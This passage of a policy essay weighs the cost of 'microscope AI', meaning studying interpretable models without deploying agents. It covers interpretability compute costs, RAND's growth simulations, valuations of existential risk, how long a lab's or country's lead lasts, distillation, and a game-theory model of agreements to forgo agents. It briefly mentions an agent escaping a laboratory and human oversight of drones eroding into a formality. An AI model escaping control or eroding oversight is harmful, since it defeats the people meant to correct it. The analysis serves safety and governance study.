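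The models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, for both training and use, as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the method as hard to scale up and as needing far more computing than normal training. A restrained developer runs a model only to study it, so the extra computing for training is a bigger problem than the extra computing for use.

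A cheaper design restricts what passes through the network instead of how it is wired. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, force the information entering part of each layer through a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. The restriction doesn't cover attention, the part that moves information between words. At 1.3 billion parameters, their model needed 6.7 times as much text as an ordinary one to predict equally well, and it took longer to process each word. They put the total training cost at 8 to 14 times normal. The top of that range seems to rely on a slowdown measured in a smaller model, and the slowdowns measured at 1.3 billion parameters give about 8 to 10 times. At 200 million parameters, the model needed 9.4 times as much text as an ordinary one, so the extra text needed fell as the models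 grew, but two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

The size of the tax also depends on which model the readable one is compared with. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) divided a network into many small "experts", each of which writes to its own slot so that their contributions can't overlap. The result was easier to read than an ordinary dense network and predicted text slightly better, with a loss of 2.417 against 2.452 (lower is better). But a standard mixture-of-experts model, which a competitor would choose instead, lets the experts' contributions overlap and scored 2.22 with about the same computing. On a typical word, it gave the correct answer about a fifth more probability than the readable version did.

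The most optimistic result comes from Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model trained by the company Guide Labs. Just before the model produces its output, an extra module rewrites its internal state as a sum of about 33,000 labelled concepts, other concepts discovered during training, and a remainder. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that smaller models trained with the module performed slightly worse than those trained without it, and that the gap did not grow with scale. At full size, Steerling could be compared only with other developers' models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. It scored about 10% below their average.

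If that holds for larger models, developers give up almost nothing for this kind of readability, but it is fairly shallow. The labels cover topics people already know about, and the main network, which does most of the computation, is as opaque as before. In a summary with the same title, Guide Labs (2026) calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model". A biologist looking for a concept nobody has thought of would have to search the unlabelled ones.

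The computing needed to train a readable model therefore rises steeply with how much of the model people want to read. A list of concepts near the output requires little extra, a large part of each layer perhaps ten times the normal amount, and complete circuits at least a hundred times. Suppose that rivals triple their training computing each year. A developer with the same budget would be about two years behind if it needed ten times the normal computing, and more than four years behind if it needed a hundred times. It could avoid the extra computing by studying ordinary models, as Goodfire did with the DNA model Pleiades, but then it would have little hope of passing Hubinger's safety check.

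### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Training costs don't include the value of the work that agents would have done. Tobias Sytsma estimated that value with a model of economic growth, comparing a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where it can replace them. Both worlds start from the same economy in 2025.

Output depends on capital and labour. In Tool World, all the workers are people:

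Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65.

Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, H is the number of human workers, and A is the level of technology, which makes each worker more productive. In Agent World, AI agents join the workforce:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65.

N is the number of agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent can match. No one can make the number of people grow quickly, but a country can add agents by buying more computers, so labour stops being scarce.

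Agents also speed up research. In both worlds, technology improves each year by

λ × R × A^0.45,

where R is the effective number of researchers and λ is a constant that makes technology grow by 0.9% in 2025. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, λR/A^0.55, which falls as A rises. Ideas get harder to find, in other words, and steady progress requires more and more researchers. If H_R is the number of human researchers, N_R the number of agents doing research, t the boost that a person gets from AI tools and a the number of human researchers an agent can match, then

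R = (1 + t) × H_R in Tool World, and

R = H_R + a × N_R in Agent World.

Nobody knows what most of these numbers will be, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain values from wide ranges.

| Assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| Boost to a researcher from AI tools (t) | 10–90% |
| Human workers matched by one agent (ω) | 1–10 |
| Human researchers matched by one agent (a) | 1–20 |
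| Full-time agents per unit of computing hardware | 0.00001–0.01 |
| Share of GDP invested in computing hardware each year | 0.3–10% |
| Earliest year in which agents can start to multiply themselves | 2026–2030 |

The assumption in the fourth row spans a factor of a thousand and affected Agent World's lead more than any other assumption did. Investment in computing hardware and the research ability of agents were also important.

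| World | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | Mean output in 2045 (Tool World = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 | – |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 | 3.55 |

Sytsma's text and tables give different figures in places, and those used here come from the tables. The text describes Agent World as ending up three times, 3.6 times or nearly four times as large as Tool World, while the table gives 3.55. In one passage an agent can match at most 10 human researchers instead of 20, and in another computing hardware loses 10% of its value each year instead of 15%.

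### Average runs and typical runs

The 3.55 is an average over simulations, and in a few of them growth is explosive and Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude richer than Tool World. One such run can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones in an average of output.

The median growth rates describe the typical case better. An economy that starts at 100 and grows by 2.0% a year reaches 149 after 20 years. At 4.6% it reaches 246, about 1.65 times as much. Even the mean growth rates, 2.0% and 5.8%, compound to a ratio of only about 2.1. The rest of the headline figure comes from averaging levels of output instead of growth rates.

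A gap of 1.65 is still enormous, roughly the difference between a rich country and a middling one, and few governments would accept it lightly. But in most simulations the gap only starts to open after 10 to 15 years, so a country that went without agents until the early 2030s might lose fairly little output. In about 2% of simulations, Tool World ends up slightly ahead of Agent World, because in those runs agents are inefficient and computers are scarce.

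Other economists expect AI to add much less to growth. Sytsma cites a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu of 0.10–0.16 percentage points of extra growth over a decade. If this is an annual figure, AI of every kind would add less than 2% to GDP after ten years, and the price of forgoing agents would be smaller still. The estimate now looks low because it predates the widespread use of agents, and AI can now do much of the work of programmers and some of the work of mathematicians. It could still prove more accurate than RAND's average if most of the economy is slow to change.

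### What the model takes for granted

Sytsma acknowledges that the direction of the result is unsurprising, because Tool World's growth is tied to the human population by definition. The advantage of agents is built into the model, which can only estimate its size. In the model, an agent is at least as productive as an average worker and can replace one perfectly. Studies so far suggest that people and AI mostly complement each other, in which case a shortage of people would hold back Agent World too.

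It also assumes that alignment is solved, that displaced workers find other work, and that there is no unrest. It sets no explicit limit on electricity, although some simulations have thousands of times as many agents as people. All of this makes Agent World look better than it probably would be. A breakthrough outside the ranges could mean that Agent World looks worse than it would be, for instance if agents made ideas easier to find rather than only adding to the number of searchers.

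For microscope AI, the most important assumption is that tools can raise a researcher's output by at most 90%. Sytsma bases this limit on studies of people using AI to help with their jobs. Those studies are weak evidence about what happens when people learn something fundamental from a model. Such knowledge could be worth much more than an assistant that cleans data.

If knowledge from models tripled every researcher's output from 2025 onwards, Sytsma's equations would give growth of roughly 3% a year, with the other values in the middle of their ranges. If research output rose fivefold, growth would be a little over 4%, not far below the median with agents. So a world without agents could in principle get most of the typical gain if people learned enough from their models.

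It would have to be an extraordinary amount, though, because the fivefold increase would have to apply to all research and begin at once. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts didn't quite double the number of puzzles they solved, even in one narrow subject with hand-picked lessons. Rivals with agents could also use whatever people learned, so the gap between the two worlds would shrink by less than this calculation suggests.

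Microscope AI is also stricter than Tool World. Sytsma's tools review literature, clean data and write code for researchers. Microscope AI, read strictly, rules out all of these uses. A country that applied the rule to everyone would have to take chatbots and coding assistants away from people who already use them. It might therefore start below Tool World, and perhaps below the line for no AI, since the model's starting point in 2025 already includes some help from AI. Knowledge read out of models would have to make up that loss before it could narrow the gap with agents.

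A looser rule that allowed tools but no agents would avoid this loss and fit the RAND comparison much better, but it would be less safe than microscope AI.

### Does a little use of agents help?

Sytsma also asks whether a country could get most of the benefit by using agents sparingly, and the answer seems to be no. Where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, the economy grew only slightly faster than Tool World. Where they made up at least 90%, annual growth by 2045 was more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points higher, depending on which passage one reads.

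This is because ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. In the simulations dominated by agents, that effect slows technological progress in the late 2030s, and progress recovers only once there are enough agents to outweigh it.

If that is right, a cautious rival that lets agents do a tenth of its research would gain little over a developer that lets them do none, at least for a while. But the simulations don't show what would happen if a country chose to use more or fewer agents, because the share of research done by agents was a result of the other assumptions. Agents took over research in the runs where computing was cheap and agents were very capable, and those economies would have grown fast for the same reasons. To find out whether the first few agents are worth having, somebody would need to hold those conditions fixed and change only the share.

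There is also reason to expect the first few agents to be unusually valuable, because laboratories can give them the work that suits them best, such as writing code, and leave the rest to people. The model treats all research as one kind of work, so it can't represent this effect.

### How much safety would be worth the price?

Forgoing agents might be worthwhile if it made the world safe enough. Sytsma calculates how large a bonus Tool World would need, in safety or anything else people value, to be as attractive as Agent World. The bonus depends on how much people dislike risk. Someone who barely minds risk would want the equivalent of 23% more output every year until 2045, which is worth 2.8 times annual GDP in 2025. Someone who strongly dislikes it would settle for 10%, or 1.2 times annual GDP.

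The cautious person asks for less because much of Agent World's appeal comes from a small chance of fantastic wealth, and cautious people care less about that chance.

These totals cover the whole period, not a single year. Sytsma puts 1.2 times US GDP at about $32 trillion. The total is smaller than one might expect because most of the gains from agents come late and he discounts the future at 8% a year, which makes a dollar in 2045 worth about 21 cents today. It also excludes everything after 2045. If the difference in growth lasted forever, the bonus would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

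*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 per person, a little more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. On that basis, a country should be willing to go without agents until 2045 if doing so reduced each person's chance of being killed by AI by somewhere between one and three percentage points. People who think the danger is far below 1% should want the agents. Many AI safety researchers put it well above 3%, and for them forgoing agents looks well worthwhile, provided that it would remove most of the danger.

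In 2024, Jones approached the same choice from the other direction. He asked what one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, a question he restates in a set of slides (Jones, 2025). The answer again depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If each doubling is worth less than the last, as many economists think, the limit falls to 2% or lower, because the extra income adds too little to people's lives to justify a larger risk of death.

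This result changes if rapid growth also cures cancer and heart disease and halves death rates. Even the more cautious people in Jones's calculation should then accept about a 25% risk of dying from AI, because they will die of something anyway and it makes little difference to them whether the cause is cancer or AI.

This is probably the strongest economic argument for agents, and microscope AI weakens it. Drug discovery is one of the areas where knowledge from a model might achieve the most without agents. If predictors could help scientists cure many of the same diseases, agents would save far fewer extra lives than Jones's example assumes, which would justify less risk. The argument would still have some force if agents brought the cures ten years earlier, especially for people who are ill now.

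Jones later examined how much to spend on reducing the danger. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, even if people care nothing about future generations, and a rough calculation supports 5%. For the United States, 1% is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026), which also reports that spending more than 20% of GDP is justified in some scenarios. Countries in effect "spent" 4% of GDP on COVID, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, according to the slides.

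Giving up agents costs the equivalent of 10–23% of output a year in Sytsma's calculation, which is at the high end of these figures. A government convinced by Jones would therefore want to compare it with other ways of spending the money. If spending 5% of GDP on safety research made agents nearly as safe as having none, giving them up would be a poor choice. It would be a more reasonable choice if nobody knows how to spend that much usefully.

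Delay also has a cost. Sytsma estimates that having agents start to multiply one year earlier would be worth about 60% of annual GDP, or roughly 5% for each month. This probably exaggerates the cost of waiting for agents, because the calculation moves the whole economy forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. On the same measure, an economy growing at 2% without agents would gain about 20% of GDP, which leaves around 40% for the agents themselves.

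### Abstaining together and abstaining alone

All of these estimates treat the world, or one advanced economy, as a single decision-maker. RAND's model has no rival countries, trade or wars. It is best read as an estimate of what everyone would lose if everyone gave up agents. People would be poorer than they could have been, but no country or company would fall behind another, and all of them would benefit from whatever safety this brought.

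If only one country gave up agents, it would fall behind its rivals. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size, and one grows at Tool World's median rate while the other grows at Agent World's. After 20 years, the first country's share of their combined output would have fallen from 50% to 38%. It would be 50% richer than when it started, so its people might be quite comfortable, but its rival could afford a much larger army and many more computers.

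A country that forgoes agents might have a smaller absolute loss than RAND's model implies. It could buy medicines that its neighbour's agents had helped to develop, read the neighbour's published research and import cheaper goods. Countries that do little research already benefit from other people's inventions. A laboratory's loss could be much larger, because its customers can leave within a month, whereas most of a country's citizens stay.

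The safety benefits shrink even more. Someone who forgoes agents while others deploy them avoids accidents with their own systems, which could be worth a lot if those systems were the most powerful in the world. But an agent that escapes from a laboratory in another country can still do harm everywhere. If a worldwide ban would reduce the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points, and one country's restraint by only a tenth as much, that country gains safety worth about a third of a year's GDP and gives up at least 1.2 years' GDP.

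## What happens to a laboratory or state that holds back alone?

A developer that gives up agents while its rivals keep them can stay ahead for a while if it starts with a lead. Olah's remaining hope for microscopes depended partly on a strong lead, which might give the developer time to learn how to align agents. How much time depends on the size of the lead and how much restraint slows the developer.

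### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the restrained developer starts L months ahead, measured in months of the rival's progress, and then advances at a fraction r of the rival's pace. After t months the rival has moved forward by t and the restrained developer stands at L + rt. The rival draws level when the two are equal, which gives

t = L/(1 − r).

A six-month lead lasts about 7 months if r is 0.18, 12 months if r is 0.5, and 60 months if r is 0.9.

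The value of 0.18 comes from the earlier example with human readers, where the restrained developer took 21.6 days to finish a project and a rival that still needed a little human work took just under four. If the rival needed no human work, r would drop to 0.09, but the lead would still last more than six months, because the rival would need six months to catch up even if the restrained developer stood still.

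Small improvements matter much more when r is already high. In the drug example, the rival finished in 51 months and the restrained developer in just under 71, so r is about 0.72 and a six-month lead lasts a little over 21 months.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that if developers slowed down together, an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. A developer that held back alone with a six-month lead would have to move at half its rivals' speed (r = 0.5) to stay ahead for one year, and at three-quarters of their speed (r = 0.75) to stay ahead for two. Nobody has measured r for a laboratory that only reads its models, but 0.75 looks optimistic because AI research involves a lot of programming and little unavoidable waiting.

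Staying ahead is also of limited use, because the rival still reaches the restrained developer's starting point after L months, whatever the value of r. If agents at that level are dangerous, the danger begins when the rival reaches it, and the restrained developer's only advantage is that it knows more than the rival by then.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a possible way to raise r. Olah hoped that researchers who understood why their models worked could design better ones deliberately instead of by trial and error. He thought the main question was whether this could beat automated methods of designing networks. If it could, reading models would speed up AI research and partly make up for the lack of agents. But he also expected models to become harder to read once they passed roughly human level, as their concepts became more alien, so r might fall when the developer most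 needed it to be high.

### How large are the leads now?

The leading American laboratories have models of similar capability. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index of model capabilities in October, Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. The best Chinese model scored 46. A month later Anthropic had a model that scored 65, so a one-point gap means very little. The index doesn't convert points into months, but for this calculation it seems reasonable to assume that Anthropic leads OpenAI by one month.

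Estimates of the American lead over China are more precise. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half months in *China's AI runs on American chips*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the hacking ability of the best closed models with that of the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), which is Chinese.

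In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a lower figure from Mozilla of 4.4 months for open-weight models. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months.

The American lead may be larger than public releases suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from a lead of six or seven months and adds about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. It also estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models.

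| Lead | Months | Lasts if r = 0.18 | Lasts if r = 0.5 | Lasts if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One top US laboratory over another (assumed) | 1 | 1 month | 2 months | 10 months |
| Closed models over open-weight ones, low estimate | 4.4 | 5 months | 9 months | 44 months |
| US over China, average since 2023 | 7 | 9 months | 14 months | 70 months |
| US over China, counting unreleased models | 9 | 11 months | 18 months | 90 months |
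| US over China, if China could not learn from US models | 13.5 | 16 months | 27 months | 135 months |

A single American laboratory has to use the top row, because its lead over China doesn't help it against American competitors. At half speed, it would fall behind them within a couple of months. Only a government that restrained all its laboratories at once could use the lower rows.

Even those rows may be too generous, because there are two ways to count a lead, as scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out. One looks back to when the leader had the rival's present ability, and the other looks ahead to when the rival will have the leader's. The formula needs the forward-looking figure, which is shorter if the rival is improving faster. Mozilla estimated that the length of task a model can handle was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models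 and every 3.9 months for open ones. At those rates, a rival that matches the leader of four months ago needs less than three months to match the leader of today. (The trend didn't last. Artificial Analysis found that the gap between closed and open-weight models had widened from 3 points to 12 by October.)

More seriously, these are leads in how well models work as agents. At least 40% of the Artificial Analysis index comes from tasks in which a model works in a computer terminal or changes a software project. A laboratory that stopped using its models this way would lose that part of its lead immediately, before r had any effect. It would keep any lead in what its models know, but nobody measures that separately.

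### Research, money and staff

Slower research hurts the restrained developer most, and the harm is probably growing. Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Assuming a constant r therefore understates the disadvantage of a developer without agents. Suppose it starts six months ahead at half the rival's speed, and the rival doubles its speed after six months. The lead shrinks to three months by then and disappears two months later, so it lasts eight months instead of the 12 it would have lasted had the rival's speed stayed constant.

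A company with no products gets no customers, and so has less money to buy computing power. Second Thoughts attributes much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's strength to early success, which attracted investment, customers and talented staff, who then produced more success. Chinese developers already compete with much less money. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and the US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Second Thoughts argues that a lag of about eight months is enough to make an AI product uncompetitive, so a laboratory that fell that far behind couldn't easily go back to selling products.

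A developer that lost most of its computing power might fall behind by less than a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose work ChinaTalk describes, estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same lead, a laboratory that lost half its computing power would fall back by a little over three months, and one that lost nine tenths would fall back by about 11.

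If training computing triples each year and methods stay the same, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing is about two years behind. Improving methods shorten that lag. In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that the cost of reaching a given level of intelligence was falling about fourfold a year. Combined with the tripling of computing, that is a twelvefold gain each year, which reduces the lag to about 11 months. But this holds only if the laboratory with less computing also gets the better methods, and it has fewer chances to discover them itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a shortage of computing makes experiments harder to run.

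A restrained developer also needs less computing than its rivals. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of the AI governance institute GovAI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining would take up only 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024. The later stages of training, which make models into good agents, would take 55%. A developer that trained only predictors could therefore match its rivals' pretraining with about a fourteenth of their computing, plus whatever it needed for experiments. Designing the model to be readable as well would take ten times the usual computing, which would erase most of the saving.

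A laboratory without users also learns less about its own models. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that developers don't truly know what a model can do until a million people have it. Users also generate training data. Records of people working with coding agents are valuable enough that Xiaomi harvested its customers' sessions, according to ChinaTalk. The loss is serious for a company that wants to build a good assistant, but it hardly matters for a developer of DNA or protein predictors, which are trained on data from laboratory experiments.

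Staff may be harder to replace. According to Second Thoughts, engineers at Google DeepMind prefer Anthropic's Claude to Google's own tools, and several reportedly threatened to leave if made to switch. They were objecting to a worse coding agent, and a developer that holds back would offer its staff none. Qian describes a similar problem at Chinese laboratories, which struggle to attract researchers from the US because they pay about an eighth as much and their shortage of chips leaves researchers less free to try new ideas.

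Some people will choose a laboratory because it is careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took more interest in such practices after losing candidates over them. But those recruits were joining a frontier company with plenty of chips and the best agents. A microscope laboratory would probably do better to recruit from other fields. Olah thought neuroscientists and systems biologists could move into interpretability because they already know how to study complicated networks that nobody designed. They write code too, but they might mind the lack of coding agents less than software engineers would.

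### What rivals can copy

A restrained developer that keeps its models to itself also deprives its rivals of the chance to distill them, which means training their own models on the outputs of a stronger one. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation gets around the protections companies have built against theft, because the copier never needs the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network. Once one Chinese developer has copied an ability, others can distill it from that developer's model.

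NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a huge scale. It says they have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that hide who the customer is. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say that it shortens development considerably. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that they owe their progress to distillation.

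The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about six and a half months for China, half of the lead that America's extra computing should produce. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following closely is even larger, since a follower can also buy older training data cheaply and copy techniques that others have already tested.

American companies have tried to stop the copying without withdrawing their products, by hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. But customers can still see a coding agent's edits and commands, and a rival can train on those. A microscope laboratory wouldn't have this problem, because nobody outside it would see any outputs.

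That protection is worth much less to a laboratory that holds back alone. Chinese companies could go on copying the other American laboratories. The agencies' advisory lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so losing access to one laboratory's models would be an inconvenience. Losing sight of a competitor's outputs would hardly slow OpenAI or Google, which have plenty of computing power of their own.

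Knowledge read out of a model may also be easier to copy than the model itself. Stealing a large network means getting terabytes of data past a company's security, but the Alzheimer's test consists of 11 measurements and a formula that would fit on a page. The findings that are easiest to extract tend to be compact and easy to check, so a rival could use them as soon as they appeared in a journal or a product. Patents and secrecy would protect medicines better than ideas about how to train networks, which any researcher who changes jobs can take with them.

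Copying can also benefit the restrained developer, which can read its rivals' papers and, more usefully, examine their models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been only four months behind the best closed ones since January. A laboratory with good interpretability tools could download and study each new open-weight model without paying to train it. As long as other developers kept publishing their weights, it would have fairly recent models to study, however far its own research fell behind. It would need a lot of hardware (Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes), and it would be reading models trained as agents, which would fail Hubinger's safety check. Other developers could also stop publishing their weights. In October, Moonshot hadn't yet released those of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

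### Laboratories that have held back

No leading laboratory has tried microscope AI, but several have kept a model or a product from the public.

In 2022 Anthropic had a first version of Claude ready shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was and didn't want to start a race. He thinks the delay had real commercial consequences, since Anthropic might otherwise have had ChatGPT's success. Four years later Anthropic's models are at the top of the Artificial Analysis index, so the delay didn't stop it from competing. But Anthropic was delaying a chatbot rather than giving up agents, and although it lost revenue and publicity, its research continued at close to full speed.

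Google waited longer and did worse. It announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but had given the public only limited access when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. One reason for its caution was concern about false or offensive answers. Second Thoughts says that ChatGPT caught Google entirely by surprise and that Google has been unable to keep pace with the two leaders since, despite having invented the key technologies and having a vast supply of chips. It blames Google's size and many existing products more than any principle, so the case is weak evidence about what a developer loses by holding back. The case does suggest that a developer can quickly lose a technical lead once a rival has the customers. It resembles microscope AI only slightly, because Google's researchers were free to use LaMDA and nobody proposed replacing it with knowledge read from its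 internals.

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, went furthest in forgoing sales, planning to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors valued it at about $32 billion in April 2025, which shows that a laboratory can raise large sums without revenue, at least if it has a famous founder. But those investors were betting that it would eventually build the most powerful AI in the world. A laboratory that promised never to deploy an agent would be offering them a quite different bet. Safe Superintelligence also did not commit to avoiding agents in its own research. Its co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025.

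The most recent case began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The restriction lasted about two months. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

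This was close to the opposite of microscope AI. Second Thoughts notes that Anthropic's own engineers could use Mythos while outsiders waited, so the company had a better coding agent than any of its competitors. Holding the model back may even have increased Anthropic's lead. The release also shows how fast that kind of advantage disappears. Moonshot announced Kimi-K3 on July 16, five weeks after Fable 5 came out, and the American agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Kimi-K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01.

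Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. This is the company's own account, but the cases above make it plausible that a laboratory can afford to sell less for a few months. We can learn almost nothing from them about what would happen if a laboratory's researchers had to work without agents, because none of these companies asked its researchers to do so.

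### What a state can do that a laboratory can't

A government can apply the rule to every laboratory in the country, so none overtakes the others by breaking it. It can also use taxes to replace the revenue a laboratory loses, buy chips for one that sells nothing, and pay for trials of drugs based on what its researchers read out of AI models. It can put up with slower growth for years, and in most of RAND's simulations the gap in output takes more than a decade to open.

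A state can also slow its rival down. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and has recently tightened its rules on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI delayed its releases because it had less access to such chips. If measures like these cut the rival's pace to a fraction q of what it was, the lead lasts

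t = L/(q − r).

With a seven-month lead and r at 0.5, cutting the rival's pace by a quarter would make the lead last 28 months instead of 14, and cutting it by half would make it last indefinitely. Nobody knows how much export controls reduce China's pace, and a state that gave up agents might have trouble persuading allies to keep enforcing them.

ChinaTalk concludes that restricting what American laboratories can use, such as computing power or AI that automates AI research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying public releases might even widen the lead, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. The restriction on automated research comes closest to microscope AI but is much milder, because the laboratories would still train agents and sell them to everyone else.

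Politicians may be unwilling to use up even a large lead. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. By the formula, staying ahead for two years takes a 12-month lead if r is 0.5, and almost 20 months if r is 0.18. Most estimates put the American lead below 12 months. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has rejected calls to slow down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". His former adviser on AI, David Sacks, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. People who think this way will try to keep a longer lead rather than use it to slow down.

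The main worry is military, and here a state is worse off than a laboratory. A country that falls behind a hostile neighbour may lose a war, while a company that falls behind can be sold or close down, and its staff will find other jobs. The Jamestown Foundation, which studies China's military and politics, found that researchers affiliated with the People's Liberation Army and China's defence industry have done much of the published Chinese work on distilling models without detection. Abilities that an American company sells to programmers may therefore reach a rival's armed forces within months.

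The American drone programme shows how hard it is to keep people involved when the work grows faster than the staff. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, whose account runs to about 2019, describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. Operational pressure showed signs of gradually reducing the pilots' control to a formality. Officials had insisted that a person would always make the decisions, but by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards. This change happened because drones had become so useful that there weren't enough people to supervise them all, not because a law or an enemy forced it.

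Those pilots only had to oversee machines that mostly flew themselves. A state that relied on microscope AI would need people to understand what its models had learned about air combat, then write it into conventional software or teach it to pilots. This might work for designing an aircraft, which takes years anyway, but it would work badly against a swarm of drones that changed tactics every few minutes.

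Nuclear weapons might still deter an invasion, but they don't deter hackers, who attack every day and are hard to identify. If China is about six months behind in hacking, its agents would be as capable as today's American ones by the middle of 2027. If the United States gave up agents now, people would have to do most of the defending against them. A government could let its armed forces and cyber defenders keep using agents, but then it would be deploying them where their mistakes could kill people or start a war while giving them up in offices and laboratories.

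## Could agreement or regulation make the restriction hold?

A developer that gives up agents while its rivals keep them soon loses its lead, so the restriction would probably last only if the rivals gave them up too. Every developer would then be tempted to cheat. How strongly depends on what it would gain by cheating and how dangerous it believes agents are.

### A game for two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to deploy agents. If both hold back, each scores 1. Each developer that deploys adds a chance q of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. If only one deploys and there is no catastrophe, it scores 1 + a for getting ahead, and the other scores 1 − b for falling behind. The table gives one developer's average score.

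| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | (1 − q)(1 − b) |
| Deploy | (1 − q)(1 + a) | (1 − q)² |

Suppose a and b are both 0.5. If the rival holds back, a developer does better by deploying when 1.5 × (1 − q) is more than 1, that is, when q is below one third. If the rival deploys, the developer does better by deploying when (1 − q)² is more than 0.5 × (1 − q), that is, when q is below one half.

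When q is below one third, each developer does better by deploying, whatever the other does, but they can both end up worse off than if they had held back. With q at 0.2, for example, each scores 0.64 if both deploy and 1 if both hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to hold back is unreliable unless someone punishes developers who break it. When q is above one half, each developer does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so they have little need for an agreement.

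Between one third and one half, each side does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A pact can hold without outside enforcement because neither side gains by breaking it first, but it collapses if either side expects the other to cheat.

Under the general rule in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a developer should cooperate if that gives it a higher average score than not cooperating, given how likely the other side is to cooperate. In this game, with q at 0.4, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 38% likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 80% with q at 0.35 and falls to 14% with q at 0.45. If agents seem slightly more dangerous, then, developers can hold back with much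 less trust in each other.

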